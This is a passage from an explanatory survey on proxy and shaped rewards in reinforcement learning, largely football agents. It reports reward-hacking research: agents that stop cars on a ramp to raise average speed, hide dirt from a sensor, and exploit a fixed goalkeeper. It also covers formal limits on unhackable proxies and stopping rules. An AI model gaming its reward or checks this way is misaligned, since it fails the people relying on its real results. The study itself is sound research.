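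The weight on the reward for running towards the ball fell quickly. Its discount factor fell too, so agents looked only a short way ahead for that reward, while they looked further and further ahead for goals. The penalty for conceding shrank almost to nothing at first and grew again late in training, after the agents had learned to score. At first both teammates chased the ball, but later they spread out and played more long passes.

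These changes fit the idea that a proxy helps unskilled agents but hinders skilled ones. However, copying can also spread reward weights that didn't help. When an agent wins because of a good network, its reward weights are copied along with the network.

Liu and colleagues ran ablations that added one component at a time. Adding evolution to plain reinforcement learning improved the agents, and adding the two dense rewards to the evolving population let the agents beat a randomly acting opponent almost from the start. The ablations do not show how much of the benefit came from changing the reward weights, because no version had dense rewards with fixed weights, and evolution also adjusted learning rates and replaced weak networks with strong ones.

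Giving each reward its own discount factor sped up early learning but led to a smaller final lead against the three test teams. Agents with separate discount factors reached an average lead of 0.2 goals after 15 billion training steps, compared with 35 billion for agents without them. However, a team with separate discount factors came first in a tournament among all the trained populations. The better version therefore depends on the opponents, as it did with the three test teams.

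In the later humanoid football project, Liu and colleagues selected agents by their results against an equilibrium mixture of the population instead of by Elo rating. An agent can raise its Elo rating by beating many near-copies of one weak opponent. In the mixture, those copies count as a single strategy, so evolution is less likely to favour reward weights that only suit the most common opponent.

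### Proxies first, goals alone later

Song and colleagues used proxies at the start of training and then dropped them. In the first phase they trained several series of football policies, each with a different shaped reward, to obtain teams with different styles. One reward subtracted 0.1 times the player's distance from the ball and added the final goal difference. It produced a team whose outfield players all chased the ball together. Another gave forwards half the penalty for conceding and defenders half the reward for scoring, to encourage players to keep to their positions. Other series were rewarded for assists, successful passes or winning the ball.

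In the second phase, a main team started from one of these policies and trained on the scoring reward alone, against a population of opponents. Each time the main team improved, the researchers trained an *exploiter*, a team whose only task was to beat it, and added the exploiter to the population. They dropped the proxy rewards because they cared only about winning and did not want to constrain what the main team learned.

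This arrangement uses the proxy when it helps most, while the team can hardly score, and drops it from the reward for the final training. The proxy can still affect the result through the starting policy, because a team that has learned to chase the ball may never try the alternatives. The exploiters reduce this risk by attacking any weakness the habit leaves.

Some of the resulting teams passed well. Two of the five-a-side teams began as exploiters that had learned to pass, and the researchers then trained them further as main teams. Another main team kept improving, but it did so by learning to distract the opposing goalkeeper and score easily. The simulator controls both goalkeepers, so they never adapted, even though the teams around them were learning. A better proxy would not have prevented this, because the team was pursuing only goals.

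How much the two phases contributed is unclear. Song and colleagues manually tuned agents to remove particularly bad behaviour and chose which policies to continue with, and they warn that the full procedure may not be reproducible. A fair test would give the same amount of training to a team that had only the scoring reward throughout.

### One policy with many sets of weights

*Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games* keeps the proxy rewards throughout training so that a user can choose the team's style. It trains a single five-a-side policy with adjustable preferences for ten kinds of behaviour, including winning, scoring, passing, holding the ball and keeping a certain distance between players. Before each match, the training program draws new preferences, which determine the teammates' shared rewards and are also an input to the network. The policy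 therefore learns to play under many different rewards and can change style without retraining. It trained first against the game's built-in program and then by self-play.

The researchers tested it with instructions for six tactics, which a language model translated into preferences. Short passing in the style of Barcelona's "tiki-taka" produced the most possession and passes. A team told to "park the bus", meaning to defend in numbers, drew very often. All-out attack produced more goals and shots than balanced play but a lower win rate, because the team also conceded more. When they varied four of the preferences in small steps, with 1,000 matches at each setting, the matching statistics changed smoothly and almost in proportion.

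Many combinations of preferences produce no clear style, so the program more often draws values under which the policy already acts decisively. The policy reached an Elo rating of 1,142 with this sampling and 1,029 when the program drew all values equally often, a gap that corresponds to winning about 66% of the available points. Each side played with random preferences in these matches, so the rating measures strength averaged over styles. It does not show how the best style would do against a team trained on goals alone.

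Song and colleagues treated a style as a starting point that the scoring reward could later override, whereas in this paper the style is part of the aim. In one comparison, the paper's own translator matched the requested styles more closely than most of the general-purpose language models did, but its teams won less often.

Self-play between such teams is not zero-sum, and the designer does not subtract one team's reward from the other's to make it so. A team rewarded for possession and one rewarded for counter-attacks can both earn high rewards in the same match. A high total reward may only mean that the opponent was rewarded for something else, so the designer has to check strength separately, by match results.

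## How optimising a proxy too hard lowers the true outcome

Early in training, a team that collects more of a well-chosen proxy usually wins more as well. With further training, the proxy may keep rising while the wins fall, which is called *over-optimisation*. An experimenter can detect it by saving the policy at intervals and plotting its true outcome against training effort, which may mean training steps, network size or anything else that helps the learner find policies with a higher proxy. If over-optimisation occurs, the plot shows the true outcome rising, peaking and then falling.

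A slow learner can do as badly at a given moment as an over-optimised one, but its true outcome has not peaked yet, so more training should help. A proxy that is wrong from the start, such as a reward for losing the ball, lowers the true outcome as soon as training begins. Incentive distortion concerns which policy earns the most proxy reward, regardless of how the learner reaches it. It leads to over-optimisation only if training passes through policies with better true outcomes and continues long enough to move past them.

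In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested a proxy reward in Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river. The true reward was for surviving as long as possible while flying smoothly, and the proxy gave too little weight to smoothness. Both rewards rose at first, but further training on the proxy then lowered the true reward. A designer who compared the two only early in training would have had good reason to trust the proxy.

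### The best of a hundred policies

A crude model of training is to try many policies and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Suppose the policies' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy equals the true value plus an independent error with the same distribution. Among 100 policies, the highest proxy score is then about 3.5 on average. True value and error contribute equally to the variation in the proxy, so on average half of that score comes from the true value. The chosen policy therefore has a true value of about 1.8, compared with 2.5 if we had chosen by true value.

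Trying more policies keeps improving the true outcome, although the proxy exaggerates the gain by a growing amount. Rare large errors in the proxy are enough to make the true outcome fall instead. The last column of the table uses the same true values with a different proxy, which is exactly right for 999 policies in 1,000 and 10 points too high for the other one.

| Policies tried | Proxy, ordinary errors | True value, ordinary errors | True value, rare large errors |
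|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

A search through 100 policies has a 10% chance of finding an overrated one. With 1,000 policies the chance is 63%, and the search almost always selects an overrated policy if it finds one, whatever the policy's true value. Across all policies, the proxy with rare large errors has a correlation of 0.95 with the true value, compared with 0.71 for the other proxy. A high correlation among ordinary policies gives little protection against choosing an overrated one, because it hardly depends on the few policies that a long search will pick out.

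### What turns the curve down

Possession values can have rare large errors of this kind. For example, the model by Overmeer and colleagues sometimes gave high values to passes to offside players. Professionals seldom attempt such passes, so these errors barely affect the model's average error. A learner that tries millions of passes will find them, and will keep playing them if the model supplies its reward.

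Other errors arise when agents play in ways that the model's training data doesn't cover. If a team of agents learns to keep eight players in the opponents' penalty area, which no professional team does, the model's estimate may be much too high or much too low. The agents learn to avoid arrangements that the model underrates and to repeat those it overrates. The errors can also grow during training as the team moves further from professional play.

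A proxy can also rise without its usual cause, even when the program measures it perfectly. Strong professional teams tend to have more possession and win more, partly because skill helps with both. A team of agents can raise its share of possession by passing among its own defenders, without becoming more skilful. Similarly, an attacker can raise the value in StatsBomb's table by luring a defender, without getting into a better position. More match data of the same kind would not correct this.

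Pan and colleagues tested whether a weak correlation between the proxy and true rewards could explain the failures in their experiments. They measured the correlation over 30 episodes for a policy from the first 1% of training and for a fully trained one. It was lower after training but usually still high, even where the trained policy did badly on the true reward. This can happen because each correlation compares episodes of a single policy, so it doesn't measure how the average true reward changes between policies. For example, a football team may win more often when it has more possession, but still win fewer matches overall than it did before it learned to keep the ball so much.

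### Faster traffic, longer journeys

The correlation was negative only in a traffic task, where cars on an on-ramp had to merge onto a busy highway. Most cars followed a standard model of human driving, and a single learned policy set the acceleration of the rest. The policy observed the position and speed of each car it controlled and of the cars directly in front and behind. The true aim was a short average journey time, and the proxy was a high average speed.

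Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and two are on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge, all 22 drive at 20 metres per second. If they stop, the highway cars drive at 25, and the average speed of all 22 rises to 22.7. Each highway car then saves 50 seconds on a five-kilometre trip, but the average journey gets longer if the ramp cars take more than 750 seconds, as they will if they never merge.

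The shift between the two behaviours happened abruptly above a certain network size, where the proxy reward jumped and the true reward dropped sharply. The drop was therefore hard to predict from the results of smaller networks.

Pan and colleagues tested nine proxies in four settings: traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and Riverraid. With larger networks, the true reward fell for five of the proxies, and in four cases the fall came with an abrupt change in behaviour. They also made agents more capable by letting the controlled cars set their acceleration more finely, which left the proxy about the same but lowered the true reward. More testing for infection in the pandemic task had a similar but smaller effect.

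Four proxies did no harm as networks grew, so greater ability does not always lead to over-optimisation. One of the four was the Riverraid proxy that lowered the true reward after longer training, so a proxy that does no harm in larger networks can still do harm when training runs longer. In the traffic task, several cars had to act together, but one policy controlled them all, so the experiment does not test what happens when each car learns separately.

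### Proxies that cannot be gamed

A proxy is unhackable if it can never rise while the true return falls. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that such proxies are rare. In one of its examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it uncleaned.

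Even that proxy fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic gets a proxy reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. One that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom 90% of the time gets a lower proxy reward, 0.9, but is worth more to the owner, 1.9.

Almost every proxy is hackable if a team can choose at random between policies. If a proxy is unhackable, some policy is best on both the proxy and the true reward, and some policy is worst on both. We can then rescale both rewards so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. Suppose a football team that passes sideways scores 0.8 on the proxy and 0.5 on the true reward. A second team chooses at random before each match, playing the best policy 65% of the time and the worst otherwise, so it averages 0.65 on both. The second team has a higher true reward than the first but a lower proxy reward, so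 the proxy is hackable. Such pairs are impossible only if every policy scores the same on both scales, and then the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

That argument lets the team pick a policy once and keep to it. Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for policies that choose each action from the current state alone. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, roughly a region in which the action probabilities can shift slightly in every direction. On such a set, an unhackable proxy either ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same value. The result still holds when only policies that do well on the proxy are considered, because they also contain an open set. Potential-based shaping is unhackable because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

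If the designer allows only a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies can exist. Skalse and colleagues stated this for any list with at least two different policies, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition to require that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, do not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always do, and a proxy that ranks one policy above the other must either agree with the true ranking or reverse it, so it cannot be both unhackable and different from the true ranking. With a third policy off the line, the proxy can treat two of them as equal and still rank the third correctly.

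The theorem covers tasks with finitely many states and actions. Under its strict definition, a proxy is hackable even if training would never find any of the policies it misranks. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy need not cause harm in practice.

### The geometry of the turning point

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically when optimising the proxy starts to lower the true return, which the theorem does not show. The paper represents each policy by its discounted visit counts. The possible policies then fill a shape with flat sides, and each reward is the direction in which its return increases fastest. Training on the proxy moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side of the shape, then along that side. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees,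 the true return rises on the first stretch but can fall along the side.

In a simplified example, a team creates $x$ good chances and $y$ long spells of possession in each match, and its energy limits it to $x+\tfrac12 y\le 10$. The true outcome depends only on $x$, but the proxy is $x+y$. The team starts at $x=y=1$.

| Stage of training | Chances | Spells of possession | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
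| Start | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Limit reached | 6.7 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| Highest proxy | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The fastest way to raise the proxy is to increase chances and possession equally until the team runs out of energy. After that, the team can raise it only by giving up chances for possession. Each chance given up allows two more spells of possession, which raises the proxy by 1, so training continues until the team creates no chances. If possession had a weight of 0.4 instead of 1, the same trade would lower the proxy by 0.2, and training would move along the energy limit towards ten chances instead. A smaller angle between the proxy and the true objective makes a fall in the true outcome less likely, but the switch between ten chances and none is abrupt.

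Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such falls are in small artificial tasks, including grids, trees and random networks of states. They drew true rewards at random and constructed proxies at various distances from them. The true return fell after some amount of optimisation in 19.3% of about 30,400 cases. This figure includes every drop, however small, and depends on how they generated the tasks, so it is not an estimate of the risk for a real proxy.

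They also derived a rule for stopping in time. Let $\eta_i$ be the visit counts after step $i$ of training, $J_F$ the proxy return and $\theta$ the largest angle that the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop at the first step where

$$\frac{J_F(\pi_{i+1})-J_F(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert}<\sin\theta\,\lVert F\rVert$$

The left side is the proxy gain per unit of change in behaviour. $\lVert F\rVert$ is the size of the proxy reward, excluding any part that does not affect how policies compare. In the football example, the angle is 45 degrees and the right side is 1. The proxy gain is 1.41 per unit at first and 0.45 along the energy limit, so under the rule the team stops at 6.7 chances, before the true outcome falls.

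The rule is safe because it is based on the worst case, but this means it can stop training too early. With a weight of 0.4, it would stop the team at about 8 chances, even though further training would have led to 10. In the artificial tasks, it prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the kind and size of task. If the designer underestimates $\theta$, the guarantee no longer holds. Visit counts are also hard to estimate in a task as large as football.

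### Proxies that track ordinary behaviour

Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks the true outcome in the behaviour they know. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases a definition of reward hacking on this. The definition requires a positive correlation $r$ between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions visited by a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. Elsewhere the two rewards may differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true return than the base policy has. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. The definition also leaves out some over-optimisation, since a team's true return can fall far below its peak and still be higher than the base policy's.

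Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true gain. Write $\pi_0$ for the base policy, $J$ for the average discounted reward per step, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_F$ for the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Then

$$\frac{J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi_0)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{J_F(\pi)-J_F(\pi_0)}{\sigma_F}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's visits have moved from the base policy's, and it grows quickly when the new policy spends more time in situations that are rare under the base policy. If the base team spends 0.1% of its time in some formation and the new team spends 5%, that change alone gives a $\chi^2$ of about 2.4. The limit does not apply if the new policy does anything the base policy never does.

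With a correlation of 0.6 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the true gain is at least 0.18 standard deviations when $\chi^2$ is 1.25. When $\chi^2$ is 4, the lower bound drops to −1.0, so the true reward may fall despite the same proxy gain. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the proxy that increases with $\chi^2$, and they tested this on tasks adapted from Pan and colleagues. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with rewards for the traffic and insulin tasks in thousands.

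| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, with penalty on changed visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Proxy, with penalty on changed action probabilities | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The proxy alone did very poorly in all three tasks, and the penalty on visits did better than the base policy. The more common penalty, on changes in action probabilities, helped only in traffic. Lowering an insulin dose slightly at each step changes each action only a little, but over many steps it can take a patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. In football, a slightly stronger preference for passing back could likewise keep a team in its own half for most of a match.

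For each penalty, the table shows the strength that gave the best true reward. A designer who could not measure that reward could not choose the strength this way. Which objective counts as the proxy also depends on what the designer wants. In the insulin task, Pan and colleagues treated the cost of treatment as the true aim and health risk as the proxy, while Laidlaw and colleagues did the reverse.

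### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that has a given correlation $r$ with the proxy under the base policy. Their method looks for the policy with the best return under the worst of these rewards. For a policy whose proxy gain is $g$ standard deviations, the worst possible true gain, also in standard deviations, is

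$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

In the example above, this limit is 0.20 when $\chi^2$ is 1.25 and −0.79 when it is 4, which is slightly higher than the limit by Laidlaw and colleagues. The formula subtracts $g^2$ because raising the proxy requires some change in visits, and only the remaining change can lower the true reward.

In their version of the traffic task, with $r=0.3$, the new method had a worst-case score of −268, against about −51,000 for Laidlaw and colleagues' method. These scores are in standard deviations and leave out situations that the base policy never visited. They also describe imagined rewards, some of which no designer would want. On the true reward, the one the designers had in mind, the new method did slightly worse than Laidlaw and colleagues' (−750 against −689), though both beat the base policy's −1,004.

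The result also depended heavily on $r$. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried nine values between 0.1 and 0.9, and seven of the resulting policies did worse on the true reward than the base policy. With matching settings, the earlier method did worse than the base policy in two cases, though its penalty varied over a narrow range. They chose $r = 0.3$ because it gave the best worst-case score, which can be calculated without knowing the true reward. They suggest estimating $r$ by measuring the true reward on a sample of situations, but say there is no principled way to choose it without such measurements.

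### Errors under strong optimisation

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact account of how optimisation magnifies errors in a proxy. It studies language models trained on a reward with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for moving away from the original model. The best policy multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{\text{reward}/\lambda}$, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the proxy overrates a response by 1 point, that response gets an extra factor, before rescaling, of 2.7 at $\lambda=1$, 7.4 at $\lambda=0.5$ and 148 at $\lambda=0.2$. Weakening the penalty can therefore make a slightly overrated response the model's usual answer.

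They also prove that averaging many proxies removes the problem if the proxies' errors cancel out, but not if the proxies share the same errors. This would limit the gain from averaging several possession-value models in football. Models trained on professional matches all lack examples of player arrangements that professionals never use, so they may overrate the same arrangements.

### The evidence in football

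The football experiments by Gu, Kurach, Song, Ma and their colleagues show that dense rewards can speed up learning or improve the final team. None of these experiments tracks whether wins peak and then fall as a team is optimised further for a possession or control proxy, so over-optimisation in football is only inferred from other tasks.

It is reasonable to infer that optimising possession values too hard would also lower the true outcome, because they have the same kinds of error as the proxies that failed elsewhere. But the traffic policies trained on the proxy alone, while football teams usually receive a reward for goals as well. If the proxy has a small weight, the total reward stays at a small angle to the true reward, in Karwowski and colleagues' terms, and the true outcome is less likely to fall.

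Over-optimisation is harder to analyse when opponents learn, because the theorems cover a single learner, or a team that acts as one, in an environment with fixed rules. When the opponents change, a correlation between the proxy and the true outcome that the designer measured against earlier opponents may no longer hold, even if the team plays exactly as before.

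## How designers test, limit and repair proxy rewards

The proxy reward can rise while the true outcome gets worse, so designers test a team with the added reward switched off. If the true outcome has worsened, they change the proxy or its weight.

### Measuring the true outcome

A plot for detecting over-optimisation is more useful if it shows both the proxy and the true outcome. In Osei's cleaning world, one agent trained on the sensor's reward alone, and another also received a penalty for hiding dirt or for still carrying some when the episode ended. At the end, the sensor counted 23 clean cells out of a possible 24 for both agents, but the first had put none of the four pieces of dirt in the bin and the second had put in two.

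The chart needs comparison runs with the same algorithm, opponents and number of steps, including one with only the task's own reward and one that uses the proxy as a potential. If a level reward makes a team worse than one trained on goals alone, but the same proxy helps as a potential, incentive distortion is the likely cause. If both versions do badly, the proxy may be guiding exploration to the wrong places. This diagnosis is not certain, because *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* cites settings where potential-based shaping substantially impairs learning even though it leaves the best policy unchanged.

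Comparing two rewards requires training several teams with each, because results vary between training runs and playing more matches with the same teams does not reduce that variation. If two teams win 50% and 55% of their matches, about 800 matches each make the gap twice its standard error, but this compares only those two teams. In Urgun and Gungor's kitchen, the delivery reward under shared bonuses had a standard deviation of 32.7 between training runs. If both rewards vary that much, the gap between their averages has to reach about 41 to be twice its standard error with five runs per reward, or about 21 with 20 runs per reward.

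The designer should test the team against some opponents not used in training or tuning, since a team can beat the opponents it trained against and still lose to others.

### How experts design rewards

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They tested how well this works in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. An agent has 200 steps. Eating relieves its hunger for one step, but it cannot eat while thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. Its true performance is the number of steps on which it is not hungry.

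In one study, thirty experts, most of them graduate students, had an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. For 53% of the experts, the policy that earned the most reward failed at the task in at least one layout. 83% of the rewards were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% were valid when food and water were in opposite corners. A designer who tests only easy layouts would miss many of these errors.

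One expert set the reward at −1 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for being only thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry and 1 for being neither. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. Even if the agent never gets thirsty on the way to the food, it earns 0.3 per step going there, 1 per step for about ten steps of eating, and −1 per step on the way back, when it is hungry and thirsty. That averages 0.13 per step. Standing at the water and drinking earns 0.3 per step, so the agent collects more reward by never going to eat.

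The expert had ranked the four conditions sensibly but had not considered how the rewards add up. In Booth and colleagues' study, 83% of the experts described this kind of ranking, while only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. The same oversight produces a level reward that gives an agent more for holding the ball than for shooting.

The researchers also tested whether a reward that works well for one learner works well for another. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by the true outcome, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings, which would be 1 if they were identical and 0 if they were unrelated, was only 0.07. For 107 rewards that the experts had written, the correlations between pairs of learning algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Part of the disagreement is probably noise, since rewards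 that work about equally well can swap ranks by chance. Still, a designer who changes the algorithm or the discount factor needs to test the reward again.

According to the study, 15 of 22 experts had fitted their reward too closely to their chosen algorithm and settings, meaning that another reward they had tried did better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This figure is less alarming than it looks, because the other reward had to do better by only 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes, or four more steps without hunger per 200-step episode. The study also covers only one simple game with a single agent. The available algorithms could learn from the game's sparse reward alone, yet 97% of the experts added shaping.

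### Small weights and caps

A small weight on the proxy reward limits how much true return the best policy can lose. If a football team receives $w$ for each step of possession, the added reward over a 3,000-step match is at most $3{,}000w$ before discounting. To keep the possible loss below a tenth of a goal, $w$ can be at most about 0.00003, a third of the weight that Lin and colleagues use. But a weight this small may give the team too little guidance to learn from.

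A cap on the total, like the one on the checkpoint reward, allows a larger reward for each event. Osei derives a stricter cap, which applies to the exploit itself. Let $P$ be the rise in the sensor's count over an episode, $D$ the number of pieces delivered to the bin, and $C$ the number of pieces hidden or still in the robot's hands at the end. Every piece that disappears from the sensor's view belongs to $D$ or $C$, so

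$$P=D+C$$

If the program caps $C$ at $K$, then $D\ge P-K$ in every episode. With $K=1$, a robot that removes three pieces from the sensor's view must have delivered at least two.

Osei proved this guarantee but did not train an agent with the cap. The agent that delivered two pieces trained with a fixed penalty for each offence, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations and the agent's deliveries fell back towards those of the agent trained without the penalty, so the penalty alone may not have been enough.

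Using the equation also requires knowing every way to fool the sensor, and nobody has a complete list for a possession-value model.

### Fading and stopping

Designers can also reduce $w$ to zero during training, so that the team ends up learning only from the task's own reward. This removes the distorted incentive, but the team may keep the habit it learned under that incentive.

Suppose a level reward has taught a team to hold the ball. After the reward is removed, a shot earns 0.1 on average and holding earns nothing, but the team can learn this only by shooting. If it shoots in one attack in 1,000 and scores from 10% of its shots, it averages one goal per 10,000 attacks.

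A policy-gradient learner is especially slow to correct such a habit. When it faces a single choice between shooting, with probability $p$, and holding, the average update to its log-odds of shooting is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is tiny when $p$ is tiny. A learner that shoots 1% of the time needs about eight times as many updates to reach 50% as one that shoots 10% of the time, and a learner that shoots 0.1% of the time needs about 76 times as many.

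A habit learned from a proxy reward can be even harder to break when an agent has teammates, because the team may have settled into a bad equilibrium of the original game, where no agent gains by changing its behavior alone. It is therefore safer to phase out the proxy reward while the agents are still exploring.

Related evidence comes from language models. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model by the Chinese company Moonshot, reports that models trained with strict limits on the length of their reasoning often kept it short even when they later had more room, and failed to use the extra length on hard problems. To fix this, the developers switched the limit on and off during training and enforced it only on problems that the model already solved often enough. This shortened the output by 25–30% with little loss of performance. The parallel with fading is imperfect,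 because a football team keeps learning after its proxy is removed.

A designer can also keep the proxy at full weight and stop training when the true outcome starts to fall. Unlike the theoretical stopping rule based on angles between rewards, this method needs only match results, but those are noisy. Suppose 20 saved versions of a team all have a true win rate of 50%, and each plays 100 test matches. The best result will be about 59% on average, just by chance. The designer should therefore test the chosen version in new matches before reporting its strength.

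Stopping too soon is also a risk, since a dense reward may help only after long training, as the checkpoint reward did with IMPALA.

### Learning how much to trust the proxy

Instead of choosing a schedule in advance, a program can adjust the proxy's weight according to its effect on the true reward. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, gave the proxy a separate weight $z(s,a)$ for each state and action:

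$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)+z(s,a)\,F(s,a)$$

This creates a *two-level optimisation*. The inner level looks for the policy with the highest shaped return, and the outer level looks for the weights whose resulting policy has the highest true return. In practice, the program alternates between the two:

1. It sets all the weights to 1 and collects experience with the current policy.
2. It holds the weights fixed and updates the policy on the shaped reward.
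3. It collects experience with the new policy and measures the true reward alone.
4. It estimates how slightly different weights would have changed the policy update, and through it the true return. It then moves the weights in the direction that raises the true return.
5. It returns to the policy update with the new weights.

The fourth step is the difficult one. With a single weight $z$, policy parameters $\theta$ and step size $\alpha$, one policy update gives

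$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\big[\nabla J_R(\theta)+z\,\nabla J_F(\theta)\big]$$

and the chain rule then gives

$$\frac{dJ_R(\theta')}{dz}=\alpha\,\nabla J_R(\theta')\cdot\nabla J_F(\theta)$$

The proxy's weight rises if the policy change that increases the proxy also increases the true return. If that change reduces the true return, the weight falls and can become negative. Hu and colleagues tested this method and two others, one that also carries forward the effects of earlier updates and one that gives the policy the weights as an extra input.

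Their first test was to balance a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps, with a true reward of −1 if the pole fell. A helpful proxy gave 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. In the version with two actions, PPO alone reached about 170 steps, and all the shaping methods came close to 200. They then used a harmful proxy that penalised the agent for straightening the pole. Agents that received it at full weight did badly throughout. Both methods that traced the effect of policy updates learned negative weights for it, and they reached about 180 steps in the version with continuous actions.

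A single learned weight did even better than separate weights when the proxy was helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere, but separate weights were best when the proxy was helpful if the pole leaned right and harmful if it leaned left. A possession reward in football might resemble the second case, because it is useful in attack but risky near the team's own goal.

The formula also shows that the program cannot evaluate the proxy if a team never scores, because it then has no estimate of which changes would raise the true return. The experiments did not test this case, since untrained agents often drop the pole and the simulated walking robots in another test received a true reward at every step.

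*Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (2021) objects that Hu and colleagues' method needs a useful proxy to begin with. Hu and colleagues' results with the harmful proxy weaken this objection, since that proxy had the wrong sign but still contained information. The 2021 paper instead uses a second learning agent to build the shaping reward from scratch. It acknowledges that this reward can mislead the first agent while it is still being learned.

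The two-level problem may also lack a clear answer. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the condition for a clear answer, which is that either one policy is best under the shaped reward or all the best policies have the same true return. In a team game, the same weights can lead to different equilibria in different training runs, so the program may attribute a chance difference to the weights. Hu and colleagues tested only single agents. Liu and colleagues instead adjusted the weights in their football populations through match results and copying.

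### Rewards written by language models

A language model can also write the reward itself. The designer describes the task and the simulator's variables, and the model writes a program that calculates a reward. Agents train on that reward, and the model uses the results to revise the program. *CRAFT* (Choi, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) used this loop for teams of robots, including two arms that had to lift a pot while keeping it level.

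In one stage, the pot never reached the required height of 5 centimetres. A model that could read images used a plot of each part of the reward during training to identify the problem, which was that the lifting reward was too weak relative to the balance reward. The revision raised the lifting weight from 80 to 200, lowered the balance weight from 2 to 1, and replaced the square of the height with the height itself. If the height is in metres, the lifting reward at 5 centimetres rose from 0.2 to 10. With the revised reward, the arms lifted the pot high enough.

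In this system, a model also uses images and measurements to classify each stage as successful or not. That classification is another proxy, so the final test should use the task's own criterion, such as the height and tilt of the pot.

In *LLM-ALSO*, Wu, Zheng and Xiong (2026) test each proposed reward before adopting it. One language model, the critic, identifies what the agents are doing wrong. Another, the generator, proposes new rewards but can only choose the strength and mix of six hand-made potentials for behavior such as approaching food or being ready to collect it together.

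The process begins with six short pilot runs, and training continues from the best one. At two later checkpoints, the program copies the team and briefly trains each copy with a different proposed reward, except for a control copy that keeps the old one. The program then uses a fixed rule to compare the copies on the task's own reward and continues training from the winner.

In one run, the control scored 0.216 at the first checkpoint and the best proposal scored 0.383, so the program adopted the proposal. At the second checkpoint, the control scored 0.765 and the best proposal scored 0.767. The program kept the old reward because the gain was too small.

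The experiments used a foraging game in which agents often have to collect food together. The table gives the average return from food during training, where 1 is the maximum.

| Task and algorithm | Food reward only | Fixed hand-made shaping | Fixed shaping chosen by one model | LLM-ALSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 grid, 2 agents, 1 food, QMIX | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| 10×10 grid, 2 agents, 1 food, QMIX | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
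| 15×15 grid, 3 agents, 4 food, QMIX | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 15×15 grid, 3 agents, 4 food, MAPPO | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

LLM-ALSO had the highest average in nine of the ten combinations of task and algorithm. On the large grid, it helped MAPPO considerably, but QMIX still collected almost nothing.

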